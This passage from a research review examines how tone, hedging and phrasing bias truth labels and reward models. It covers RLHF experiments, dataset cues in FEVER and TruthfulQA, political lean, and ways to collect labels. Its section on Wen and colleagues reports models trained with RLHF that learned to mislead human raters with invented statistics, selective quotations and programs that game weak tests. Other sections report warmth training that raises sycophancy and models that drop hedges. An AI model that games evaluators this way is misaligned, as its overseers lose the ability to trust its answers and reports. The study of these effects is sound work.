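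of the time. This is about as large as the preference in the labels, so differences in accuracy could explain all of it. The accuracies come from quiz questions and not from the texts that raters compared, so the calculation shows only that the explanation is possible.

The objection is weaker for reward models, because Fein and colleagues compared hedged and plain versions of the same answer. Skywork-Llama-8B penalised hedges almost regardless of whether it could verify the answer. It scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged one at least 93% of the time on questions it got right, and at least 87% of the time on questions it got wrong. When both answers were wrong, it nearly always scored the plain one higher too. A reward model that cannot check a fact could arguably be right to treat a hedge as a clue, but if it used hedges sensibly, it should penalise them on questions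 it can answer and reward them when the answer is wrong.

A penalty for hedging may match accuracy in the labels but stop matching it during training. Suppose a chatbot gives 60 plain answers, of which 90% are true, and 40 hedged ones, of which 50% are true. Raters who prefer the plain answers are favouring the more accurate group. Training then teaches the chatbot to drop its hedges, which is easier than correcting its mistakes. It now gives 100 plain answers, of which 74% are true. The number of errors is the same, but readers can no longer use the hedges to decide which answers to check.

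Zhou and colleagues had 25 people answer trivia questions about capital cities with help from an imaginary AI called Marvin. The players saw only the start of Marvin's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain or expressed certainty, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it was hedged. In other versions of the game, each with 25 new people, players also learned after each round whether they had decided correctly.

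| Marvin's wording | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Boosters on true answers, hedges on false ones | 97% over all 50 rounds |
| Five boosted false answers in the first 20 rounds | 76% early on, 86% later |
| Five hedged true answers in the first 20 rounds | 66% early on, 98% later |

Players recovered from misplaced hedges but not fully from misplaced confidence, even though Marvin's wording was accurate in the last 30 rounds. If this holds for real chatbots, removing too many hedges does more lasting harm than adding too many. The players had no other way to judge the answers, so tone probably influenced them more than it would in everyday use.

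### The tone and accuracy of trained chatbots

Zhou and colleagues also found that versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 without RLHF used more hedges than boosters when given prompts like those in the multiple-choice test, while versions with RLHF used more boosters. Hosking and colleagues saw preliminary signs that RLHF had made Llama 2 unusually assertive.

Many of the prompts asked the models to express their confidence, so they often had to choose between a hedge and a booster, and the hedge had the lower reward. This could explain why boosters increased even though raters did not favour them. Without such a request, only about 5% of answers contained either. A penalty on hedges alone would produce this result, though the models may have learned to answer multiple-choice questions plainly for other reasons. RLHF was also not the only difference between the versions, since the Llama 2 comparison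 included an extra stage of training on example answers.

Tone can also affect accuracy indirectly. Even if raters like a friendly answer without believing anything false, a chatbot trained to be friendly could become less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five language models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They instructed GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot responses warmer without changing their meaning or facts, then trained each model on the rewrites.

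The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average, 8.6 on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. All but the smallest model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the change.

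Three of the models also received the same training on responses rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates rose by as much as 3 points or fell by as much as 13, so the training procedure does not explain the harm. Differences in answer length explained little of it either. But the warm style included "validating language", which is close to agreement, and the researchers checked only 50 of the rewrites against the originals. The models may have learned from some of the training examples to agree with users as well as to sound kind.

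Ibrahim and colleagues did not use raters' preferences in this training. They suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness, but they did not test this. Their results show that a warm style can make a model less accurate, but they don't show how often RLHF produces that style. For developers, the results mean that even a harmless-looking preference for tone can lead to false answers.

### Training on verdicts about truth

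Most of this evidence comes from preference labels. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the nearest test for truth labels in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge whether a model's answers were correct, using answers from before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program the model wrote and could run their own tests on it. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

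Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. The other had learned from people's evaluations of similar answers and arguments, made without a time limit. Using the second is much closer to training on truth labels. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate how the students checked them.

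| Training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions: evaluations of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Raters accepted 24.1 percentage points more of the model's wrong answers after it was trained on the task's own evaluations, and 18.3 points more of its wrong programs. The answers were hardly more accurate than before. Rewards based on evaluations of correctness did no better in this respect than rewards based on general preferences. When the researchers rewarded answers that were actually correct, accuracy improved and the model misled raters far less, which suggests that the earlier rewards caused the problem.

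The rise in accepted falsehoods probably means that raters became worse at telling true answers from false ones, not just readier to say "true". In the second row, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Greater readiness to say "true" could explain that error rate by itself only if most of the answers were false.

Tone was at most part of the cause. The trained model invented statistics, picked misleading quotations from the passage and argued more consistently for wrong choices. Its programs became harder to read and passed the few tests that students wrote. These are changes in content, and an invented statistic could deceive a rater in any tone. The conditions also made deception easy. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too much to read in three minutes, and raters were already wrong on more than 40% of the questions before RLHF. The models were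 small by current standards, and the programming result comes from only ten people and is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

None of these experiments measured a tone effect in truth labels and then trained a chatbot on those labels, but we can estimate the likely result from the invented test of 200 answers. In that test, confident wording added about 0.63 to the log-odds of a "true" verdict, whether or not the claim was true. A reward model that learned those log-odds would give every confident answer about 0.63 extra points. This does no harm when a developer compares two equally confident models, but a chatbot in training can change its tone, so the shift in raters' response bias becomes an incentive to sound confident.

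Truth labels could still be the safer choice. In the same test, being true added 2.23 to the log-odds and confident wording added 0.63, so a plain true answer would score well above a confident false one. If the reward model cannot recognise which claims are true, it will learn less of the truth effect but probably most of the wording effect. A developer can estimate both effects in the raters from the regression before training, then score the same paired rewrites with the trained reward model to see how much of each effect it has learned.

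## Whether datasets of true and false statements carry loaded phrasing

Developers can avoid relying on raters' impressions by training on statements they already know to be true or false. A writer takes a fact from an encyclopedia, alters it to make a falsehood, and labels both versions. Tone cannot sway these labels, but if the writer words false statements differently from true ones, a reward model can learn the wording instead of the facts.

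### Negation in refuted claims

FEVER is a dataset of 185,445 claims for training and testing automatic fact-checkers. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), annotators wrote claims from random Wikipedia sentences and then varied them, for example by paraphrasing or negating them. Annotators then labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to decide. When negating claims, they tended to just add "not", so FEVER's creators redesigned the writing screen to highlight such cases.

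Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained the language model BERT to predict these labels from the claim alone, without the Wikipedia evidence. BERT was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. Negative phrases were the strongest clues to a refuted claim. In the training data, 83% of uses of "did not" and 88% of uses of "failed to" were in refuted claims.

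BERT had learned from Wikipedia, so it might have used that knowledge to recognise some false claims. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler model twice, once with word representations learned from other text and once with random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the advantage over guessing came from patterns in the claims themselves.

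Fact-checking models relied on such phrases even when they were given the evidence. The researchers tested this by writing counterparts to some of FEVER's claims. The original claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" came with a passage confirming it. Its counterpart, "Aristotle did not visit Athens", came with an invented passage saying he never went there. The researchers also swapped the passages, so that each claim was supported once and refuted once and its wording could not predict the answer. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

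Later dataset builders tried to prevent the problem. *Fact or Fiction* (2020) describes a dataset of scientific claims in which an expert wrote the negations and avoided obvious words such as "not". *FEVEROUS* (2021) describes another dataset, for which the builders monitored how strongly words were associated with labels during annotation. A model given only the claims scored 58%, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common label.

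### Surface cues in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests language models on questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reported that a simple procedure could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, by comparing the answers with one another. For example, it could rule out two answers that meant the same thing. Lin, Chua and Evans responded with *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which offers one true and one false answer to each question. They chose the false answers by hand and kept them similar to the true ones in format and length where possible.

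The wording of an answer still often indicated whether it was true. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) measured six features of each answer: whether it opened with a negation, how many negations it contained, how much it hedged, how long it was, how long its words were, and how varied its vocabulary was. A logistic regression on these features classified 68.9% of answers correctly as true or false; guessing would get 50%. According to the project's website, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

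Accuracy fell to 58.2% without the negation features but was still 68.0% without the hedging feature. True answers in this dataset often need negation, since the truthful reply to a question about a superstition may be that nothing happens. In FEVER, however, negation is a sign of a false claim. A model that learns the cue from either dataset has therefore learned how people worded the statements rather than how to recognise truth.

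Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that most reinforced these cues, which left 476 of the 790 pairs and reduced the regression's accuracy to 52.2%. They trained classifiers on the full and reduced datasets and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and extra length typical of true ones. A classifier based on the language model Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer 26.7% of the time after training on the full dataset and 45.0% after training on the reduced one. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly on these pairs, but none changed significantly on naturally worded pairs.

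Length can be an even stronger cue. In part of HaluEval, which tests whether models recognise made-up answers, the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. The same six features separated the true answers from the false ones almost perfectly.

### Political lean after training on facts

Negation and length have little to do with connotation. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), gives the strongest hint that loaded phrasing plays a role. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets: TruthfulQA, FEVER, the science questions in SciQ, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods generated by GPT-4 and Gemini. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on each dataset, giving 12 combinations.

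They then had the models score TwinViews, a set of 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. MIT News' *Study* (2024) gives the example of a pair contrasting paid family leave "mandated by law to support working parents" with leave that is "voluntary and determined by employers". The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models trained on human preferences also leaned left.

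The 12 results are not independent, because they all come from one family of models and one set of political statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the statements, and if it gave the left-leaning ones a more measured tone, that could have affected every result. Fulay and colleagues say they told the model to keep each pair similar in style and length, but the prompt printed in their appendix contains no such instruction. They acknowledge they cannot rule out a systematic difference in style.

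One of the two explanations they tested was that the truth datasets contained political material. A keyword search and manual check found such material in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. They removed it before training, so explicit political content does not explain the lean.

The other explanation was that wording associated with falsehood also happened to be more common in right-leaning statements. To check this, they trained a naive Bayes model, which counts how often single words and sequences of two or three words occur in true and false statements. It scores a new statement *s* by adding up the evidence from each word or sequence *w*:

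$$\log\frac{P(\text{true}\mid s)}{P(\text{false}\mid s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} + \sum_{w\in s}\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{true})}{P(w\mid\text{false})}$$

In the two-answer version of TruthfulQA, "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, a ratio of about four to one. A model that scored words by the log of this ratio would add about 1.4 to a statement's score for each "no", even in a political statement such as "There should be no limits on gun ownership". The model could thus learn a political preference from data with no political content.

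The naive Bayes model leaned the same way as the reward models for the generated facts, which makes style a plausible cause there. For the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relationship to theirs. Fulay and colleagues concluded that style probably does not explain most of the reward models' lean, and they did not identify its source. Negation is especially unlikely to be a common cause, because it is associated with true statements in TruthfulQA and false ones in FEVER.

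However, the check could easily miss connotation. A naive Bayes model treats "disastrous" and "ruinous" as unrelated, while a neural network represents them as similar. A reward model trained on data where "disastrous" appears mainly in false statements might therefore also give a lower score to a political statement containing "ruinous", even if "ruinous" never appeared in that data. Tone can also depend on a whole sentence rather than any three words in a row.

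TwinViews contains loaded wording. In a pair about clean energy, the left-leaning statement includes the phrase "create jobs and lead to a more sustainable future", while the right-leaning one includes the claim that subsidies "distort the market and waste taxpayer money". The two statements make different claims rather than wording the same claim differently. Researchers could test the role of tone by rewriting both sides neutrally and scoring them again, but Fulay and colleagues did not.

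### Other explanations for the lean

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with other models or with neutral wording. *Fair or Framed?* (Yoo and Shin, 2025) reused TwinViews statements, but to study political bias in AI-written news. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that larger language models leaned further left when responding to political statements. This matches the trend with size, but those models had not been trained specifically on truth data.

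The lean may come from the models' earlier training. *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, suggests that language models may already associate truth with some political views, and that training on facts may strengthen the association. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that other preferences depend on the starting model. Even with identical preference data, reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual success and freedom, while those built on Gemma did so for words about love and friendship. These differences are not left–right ones, and Fulay and colleagues trained only Pythia models on truth data.

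Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model trained to be truthful will agree with expert consensus, which the far right more often rejects on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. This fits the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found on climate and energy. It fits their other results less well, because the truth-trained models leaned left most strongly on labour unions and leaned right on taxes and the death penalty. Many TwinViews statements are also opinions about what governments should do, which facts alone cannot settle. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues' results in support, so the argument is not independent evidence.

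### Evidence on emotional tone

Research on fake-news detectors gives more direct evidence about tone. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) used a language model to rewrite articles from three datasets in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing the facts. Detectors tended to classify neutral articles as real and emotional ones as fake. Some of the detectors had been trained on these datasets, so they may have learned from them to associate emotional tone with fake news.

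But models can make the same mistake without such training. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) asked three general-purpose language models whether articles from the same three datasets were real or fake. Sensational and emotional rewrites reduced accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level, while neutral and objective rewrites did little harm. The models may therefore have learned to associate emotional language with falsehood before any training on truth labels. Singh and colleagues caution that GPT-3.5 produced all the rewrites and that unfamiliar text might make the models worse at any task.

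The only evidence for short factual statements is anecdotal. In a forum comment in *How does an LLM explain it's unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?*, one person reports that a language model relied heavily on whether answers were "nuanced" or "exaggerated". That distinction is closer to connotation than a count of negations is.

There is strong evidence that negation and length predict the labels in some truth datasets, but only weak evidence that loaded phrasing does. The news experiments are suggestive, but no study has isolated connotation in a dataset of short true and false statements. Loaded phrasing could have contributed to the political lean, but the experiments do not show that it did.

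### Checking a dataset before training

A dataset builder can look for cues in the wording by training a model on the statements alone, with any question or evidence hidden, and testing it on statements it has not seen. The true and false versions of a fact should both be in the training data or both in the test data. A word-counting model is a good start because it is easy to inspect which words affect its predictions. A large language model can detect subtler wording, but it may also have learned the answers from its earlier training. Namjoo and colleagues describe an experiment in which a large language model reached 83% on the two-answer version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions, and some of that score may have come from facts it had already learned.

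The accuracy of a wording-only model needs to be compared with the accuracy of always giving the most common label. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses a sample from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC in which always answering "refuted" scores 66%, so a wording-only model that scored 66% there would have done no better than that constant answer. With a small dataset, the builder can also swap true and false labels at random within pairs and retrain the model many times to see what accuracy chance alone produces.

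If the model beats the baseline, the next step is to find the words responsible. Ranking them by how often they occur with one label puts rare words first, so Schuster and colleagues used local mutual information, which also takes frequency into account:

$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Here *p*(*w*, *l*) is the share of all word sequences in the dataset that are *w* and occur in a statement with label *l*. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 word pairs, a third of them in refuted claims. A pair that occurs five times, always in refuted claims, scores about 0.00005. A pair that occurs 1,000 times, 830 of them in refuted claims, scores about 0.0076, because it appears in far more statements.

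To test for loaded phrasing in particular, the builder can have people who do not know the labels rate each statement's tone. If the ratings still predict the labels in a regression that includes negation, length and topic, tone is probably giving something away. A word such as "cruel" may be part of the claim itself, so deleting every loaded word is not a safe remedy. Other remedies have costs too:

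| Remedy | Cost or limit |
|---|---|
| Write counterparts with the opposite label | Too expensive for a large training set, according to Schuster and colleagues |
| Give more weight to statements that break the pattern | Raised BERT's accuracy on the balanced FEVER test only from 58.3% to 61.6%, and lowered it on ordinary claims from 86.2% to 84.6% |
| Remove the pairs that reinforce the pattern | Cost TruthfulQA 40% of its pairs, including nine of the ten on politics |
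| Rewrite every statement neutrally | May change a claim, so someone has to check its truth again |

After rebalancing, the builder should repeat the test with a different kind of model. The six features that Namjoo and colleagues measured revealed less in FEVER than in TruthfulQA, but in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a language model that read only the claims told FEVER's supported claims from its refuted ones 79.1% of the time.

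## Collecting truth labels that depend less on tone

A dataset builder can look for telltale wording before training, but a developer who needs truth judgements on new AI answers still has to ask people, and the wording may influence them. The developer can try to reduce the effect of tone before raters read an answer, while they judge it, or afterwards. Researchers have tested few of these remedies by showing raters the same claims in different tones, so the evidence for most of them is indirect.

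### Rewriting answers in neutral wording

A language model can rewrite all the answers in the same tone, so that raters cannot favour one for its tone. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) includes a prompt for a strict version, in which a model rewrites two answers in the style of a third response and keeps them identical except for the substance. The Kilimanjaro answers would become "Mount Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania" and "Mount Kilimanjaro is in Kenya". This suits questions with short answers, but two long answers may still differ in almost every sentence.

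The evidence comes from AI judges rather than human raters. AI judges tend to favour their own answers, and in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), restyling the answers reduced one measure of this preference from 18.7% to 7.2% for a small Llama model and from 3.3% to 1.4% for a larger one. The new styles were "attractive" or "humorous" rather than neutral.

Belem and colleagues found that a language model can also change how certain a claim is when rewriting it, so someone has to compare each rewrite with its original, which adds a second reading to every label. A useful check comes from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which asked its two annotators to set aside the added stylistic feature and say whether the response that was better before the rewrite was still better.

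Even with a perfect rewrite, raters judge a text that no user will read. A chatbot that frightens people with accurate statistics would still be rated truthful, so a developer who cares about framing has to collect separate labels for it from the original answers.

### Checking one claim at a time

According to *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), the 2023 method FActScore introduced the evaluation of long AI answers as lists of "atomic" facts, each a single checkable statement. Later systems automate more of the process. SAFE runs a Google search for each fact, and VeriFastScore batches its searches by sentence. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims and reuses evidence, because checking each claim separately is resource-intensive and repeats searches. *TriQua* (2026) extracts only objective statements that a fact-checker could in principle verify. Developers can also split answers into single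 claims for human raters to judge.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected truth labels for 170 AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. A language model split the answers into 1,913 claims, and three professional annotators compared each claim with up to ten web pages from an approved list of sources. This cost about $7.50 per claim, or about $85 for an average answer of 11.3 claims. When two other annotators relabelled 50 claims using the passages already chosen as evidence, all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them.

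Some claims received no verdict because the evidence neither supported nor contradicted them (29% of all claims) or because they were opinions or otherwise impossible to check (9%). If one annotator found evidence and the others did not, Niwa and colleagues kept the verdict based on evidence. By contrast, NVIDIA's procedure for HelpSteer3-Preference could delete the verdict of a lone rater who had looked something up.

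Splitting an answer into single claims should weaken tone effects, because each claim gives a rater less prose from which to form a general impression. But Niwa and colleagues' annotators also read the full answer, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a screen that displayed each claim with its original sentence and the surrounding ones. Annotators need this context to understand some claims, but it also exposes them to the answer's tone. A project could show the claim alone first and let raters open the context only if they need it. Loaded words can also remain in the claim itself, because some splitters keep the original vocabulary. The instructions in *FactReasoner* (2025) tell the model to avoid paraphrasing where possible, so a phrase like "murders soared" would probably stay unchanged.

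Other splitters remove too much. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) tells the model to leave out hedges unless the hedges themselves assert a fact. Suppose an AI answer reads, "The ferry hit the pier at 6:40. The captain was probably asleep, and there may have been a steering fault." The answer fits the evidence available at the time, but it later turns out that the captain was awake and the steering worked.

| Statement in the answer | Fits the evidence at the time? | Claim without the hedge | Label |
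|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry hit the pier at 6:40 | Yes | The ferry hit the pier at 6:40 | True |
| The captain was probably asleep | Yes | The captain was asleep | False |
| There may have been a steering fault | Yes | There was a steering fault | False |

The answer now scores one out of three, the same as an answer that stated both guesses as certainties. That is fine if the developer only wants to know how often the chatbot's guesses are right, but the score doesn't show whether the chatbot warned readers that it was guessing. It is safer to store the hedge in a separate field and collect two labels, one for whether the underlying claim is true and one for whether the evidence justified the stated confidence.

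Scoring rules can also treat uncertainty differently in whole answers and in single claims. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) gives no points to a claim that its AI judge labels uncertain, but gives 0.25 points to an uncertain whole answer because a hedged answer still conveys some information. Scores from the two formats are therefore not comparable.

### Separate questions and supplied sources

If raters are asked about truth and style separately, they can record a dislike of the wording under style. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) describes a form that asked annotators which of two answers they preferred, whether the two reached the same conclusion, whether one had more complete support, and whether its citations added anything of substance. Such a form takes longer to fill in, and a rater's general impression of an answer can still affect every judgement.

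Question order probably matters too. Hosking and colleagues' results on error checking and Ye and colleagues' results on repetition both support asking about truth before quality or style, although neither set of results concerns tone.

Giving raters the right answer has more direct support. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine people with reference answers judged whether answers to trivia questions were correct. Three people saw 100 answers in plain wording, three saw them with boosters and three saw them with hedges. Accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% respectively. About 85% of the answers in the full benchmark are correct, so raters who were more inclined to reject hedged answers would probably have been less accurate.

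This is a small test. If the 300 verdicts on each version were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of hedging would run from about −6 to +5 percentage points. Agreement between raters was also somewhat lower for hedged answers (0.68) than for plain ones (0.79). Comparing a name or date with a reference answer is easier than checking a paragraph against a web page, so giving raters sources may help less than giving them a reference answer.

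Giving raters sources can also change what the label means. *VetScore* (2026), a study of AI answers about veterinary medicine, told experts to judge whether the supplied excerpts supported a claim, regardless of whether the claim was correct. If an excerpt is outdated, for example, experts could correctly label a claim as supported even though it is false.

### Expertise and time

Wu and Aji's test with planted errors suggests that experts are better at noticing false statements without help. The test used preference labels and did not vary how confident the answers sounded, so it is only indirect evidence that experts resist a confident tone.

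Experts do not always agree about truth either. In *NewsBench* (2026), their agreement on claims in AI news reports was 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disputes were about how strictly to apply the standard, such as whether the evidence justified saying that "most states" held a certain view. Clear rules for such words may therefore improve consistency as much as more expertise would. *VetScore* used a pilot round to select annotators and improve the guidelines, and its veterinary experts' agreement was 0.62.

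More time should help raters who can use it to look things up. At the rates Hosking and colleagues paid, allowing ten minutes per pair of answers instead of three would raise the labour cost per pair from about £0.65 to £2.17. The size of the benefit is unknown because none of the experiments on tone varied the time limit. Extra time also helps little if raters see no reason to doubt a claim.

### Paying for accuracy

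A bonus for correct verdicts gives raters a reason to check. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how payment changes people's behaviour when AI advice is wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model almost always got wrong.

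In the last three experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. Participants in the AI groups could ask for advice in Studies 2 and 3, but it appeared automatically in Study 4.

| | No AI, no bonus | No AI, bonus | AI, no bonus | AI, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Correct answers, Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
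| Correct answers, Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |
| Declined to answer, Study 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, Study 3 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Declined to answer, Study 4 | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Among participants who could ask an AI for advice, the bonus raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points. They also asked for advice less often. In Study 3, for example, they asked on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3. But they remained much less accurate than people who had no AI, and they rarely admitted not knowing an answer. In Study 2, when there was no bonus, access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

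Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest that a bonus makes people somewhat less willing to accept whatever an AI tells them, although in two of the three experiments it made no difference to accuracy when participants answered without AI. The results do not show that a bonus reduces tone effects, because the experiments did not vary the tone of the advice and participants answered questions instead of rating answers.

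A rating project can set the payments so that raters use a "cannot tell" option when they should. If a correct verdict earns *G*, a wrong one costs *L*, and "cannot tell" pays nothing, a rater who wants to earn the most should give a verdict only when the chance *p* of being right satisfies

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

When the reward for a correct verdict equals the penalty for a mistake, as in these experiments, the threshold is 50%. If a mistake costs three times what a correct verdict earns, the threshold rises to 75%. The project can pay such bonuses only on claims whose truth it already knows, so it has to mix some of these claims into the work without telling raters which they are. Paying raters for agreeing with the majority would be cheaper, but it would reward them for sharing the majority's bias.

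### Highlighting, verification buttons and AI critiques

Marking subjective language could help raters notice an attempt to influence them. Shokri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Highlighting Subjective Language on Perceived News Trustworthiness* with 136 people and 17 articles about COVID-19 vaccination. Each person read ten articles twice, once in plain text and once with the subjective sentences highlighted in yellow, and rated their trust in each version from 1 to 4. Highlighting lowered the average rating from 2.68 to 2.47. Two-thirds of the ratings did not change, and 14% rose.

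All the articles were true, and the instructions defined trust as how fair and unbiased the author seemed. So the experiment shows that highlighting can change how people judge framing, but not whether it helps them tell true claims from false ones. If the lower trust also affected truth labels, the labels for these articles would have been less accurate. Participants saw both versions, so many could have guessed what the researchers expected. It is safer to add highlights only after the rater has judged whether the answer is true.

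A verification button encourages people to look at evidence. In their experiment on conversational health chatbots, Liao and Sundar gave some participants a warning icon, some an optional button for checking the answer, and some a button they had to click to continue. McVerry reports that nearly half of the participants given the option checked the information, and that trust fell only among those who clicked. People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical. Every answer was false, so the experiment could not show whether the button would preserve trust in true answers. A rating project can require raters to open a source before they submit a verdict, but it cannot ensure that they read it.

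Another option is to show raters an AI critique that points out possible errors, but raters may simply adopt the AI's opinion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave annotators AI-suggested labels for subjective tasks, in an experiment with 350 people and 7,000 annotations. The suggestions did not make annotators faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels strongly towards the AI's. AI models evaluated against these labels appeared more accurate than when evaluated against labels from unaided annotators.

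Changing how an AI's advice is displayed may not help people judge whether it is correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice in 75% of trials. Across all versions of the display, people rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. The display version affected how often people followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong advice.

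A critique that quotes a sentence and links to a source gives raters more to check than a suggested label does, so it may do less harm. Raters should still record a verdict before reading the critique, then record any change. The developer can then compare both verdicts with an answer key to see whether the critiques help.

### Adjusting for style after the ratings

Public leaderboards adjust rankings for style without changing any votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style features to the Bradley–Terry model:

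$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big)$$

Here β is a chatbot's strength, *z<sub>f</sub>* is the difference between the two answers in feature *f*, and γ<sub>f</sub> is how strongly that difference predicts the vote. The features were length, which had the largest effect, and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The length difference is divided by the combined length, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025.

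Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the method to emoji and to five tones, from very negative to very positive. A language model classified the answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Voters were choosing the answers they preferred, so this result does not show that they believed very positive answers more.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the purpose of style control as estimating what people would prefer if all answers had the same style. The estimate is right only if differences in style do not also reflect differences in quality. Suppose chatbot A leads B by 0.30 in the raw ranking, which means winning 57% of votes, and the style adjustment removes 0.25 of that lead because A's answers are longer. The adjusted lead is 0.05, or 51% of votes. But if half of the length effect comes from longer answers being more complete, the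 fair lead is about 0.175, or 54%. The votes alone are not enough to determine which figure is right.

The method also assumes that a feature has the same effect in every vote, unless the developer adds terms that let the effect vary. In Zilinskas and colleagues' French data, one standard deviation more bold type was associated with 30% higher odds of winning after a single question, but only 7% higher odds in longer conversations. On the site's live leaderboard, turning style control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and one Mistral model from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, because they found no evidence that the adjusted one measures ability better.

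For truth labels, a developer with an answer key can make a better-founded correction. The same raters judge claims of known truth in each tone, which gives *H* and *F*, the shares of true and false claims that they call true. If they call a share *q* of a chatbot's claims true, the estimated share that really is true is

$$p = \frac{q - F}{H - F}$$

In the invented test of plain and confident wording, *H* and *F* were 80% and 30% for plain answers, and 88% and 45% for confident ones. Suppose two chatbots both make true claims 70% of the time, one in plain wording and the other in confident wording. Raters would call 65% of the first chatbot's claims true and 75% of the second's. The formula returns 70% for both:

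$$\frac{0.65-0.30}{0.80-0.30} = 0.70, \qquad \frac{0.751-0.45}{0.88-0.45} \approx 0.70$$

The correction requires test claims that are about as difficult as the chatbots' own. It also roughly doubles any sampling error in *q*, because it divides by about one half. It corrects only the totals, so a reward model trained on the individual labels would still learn their errors.

### AI judges and automatic checks

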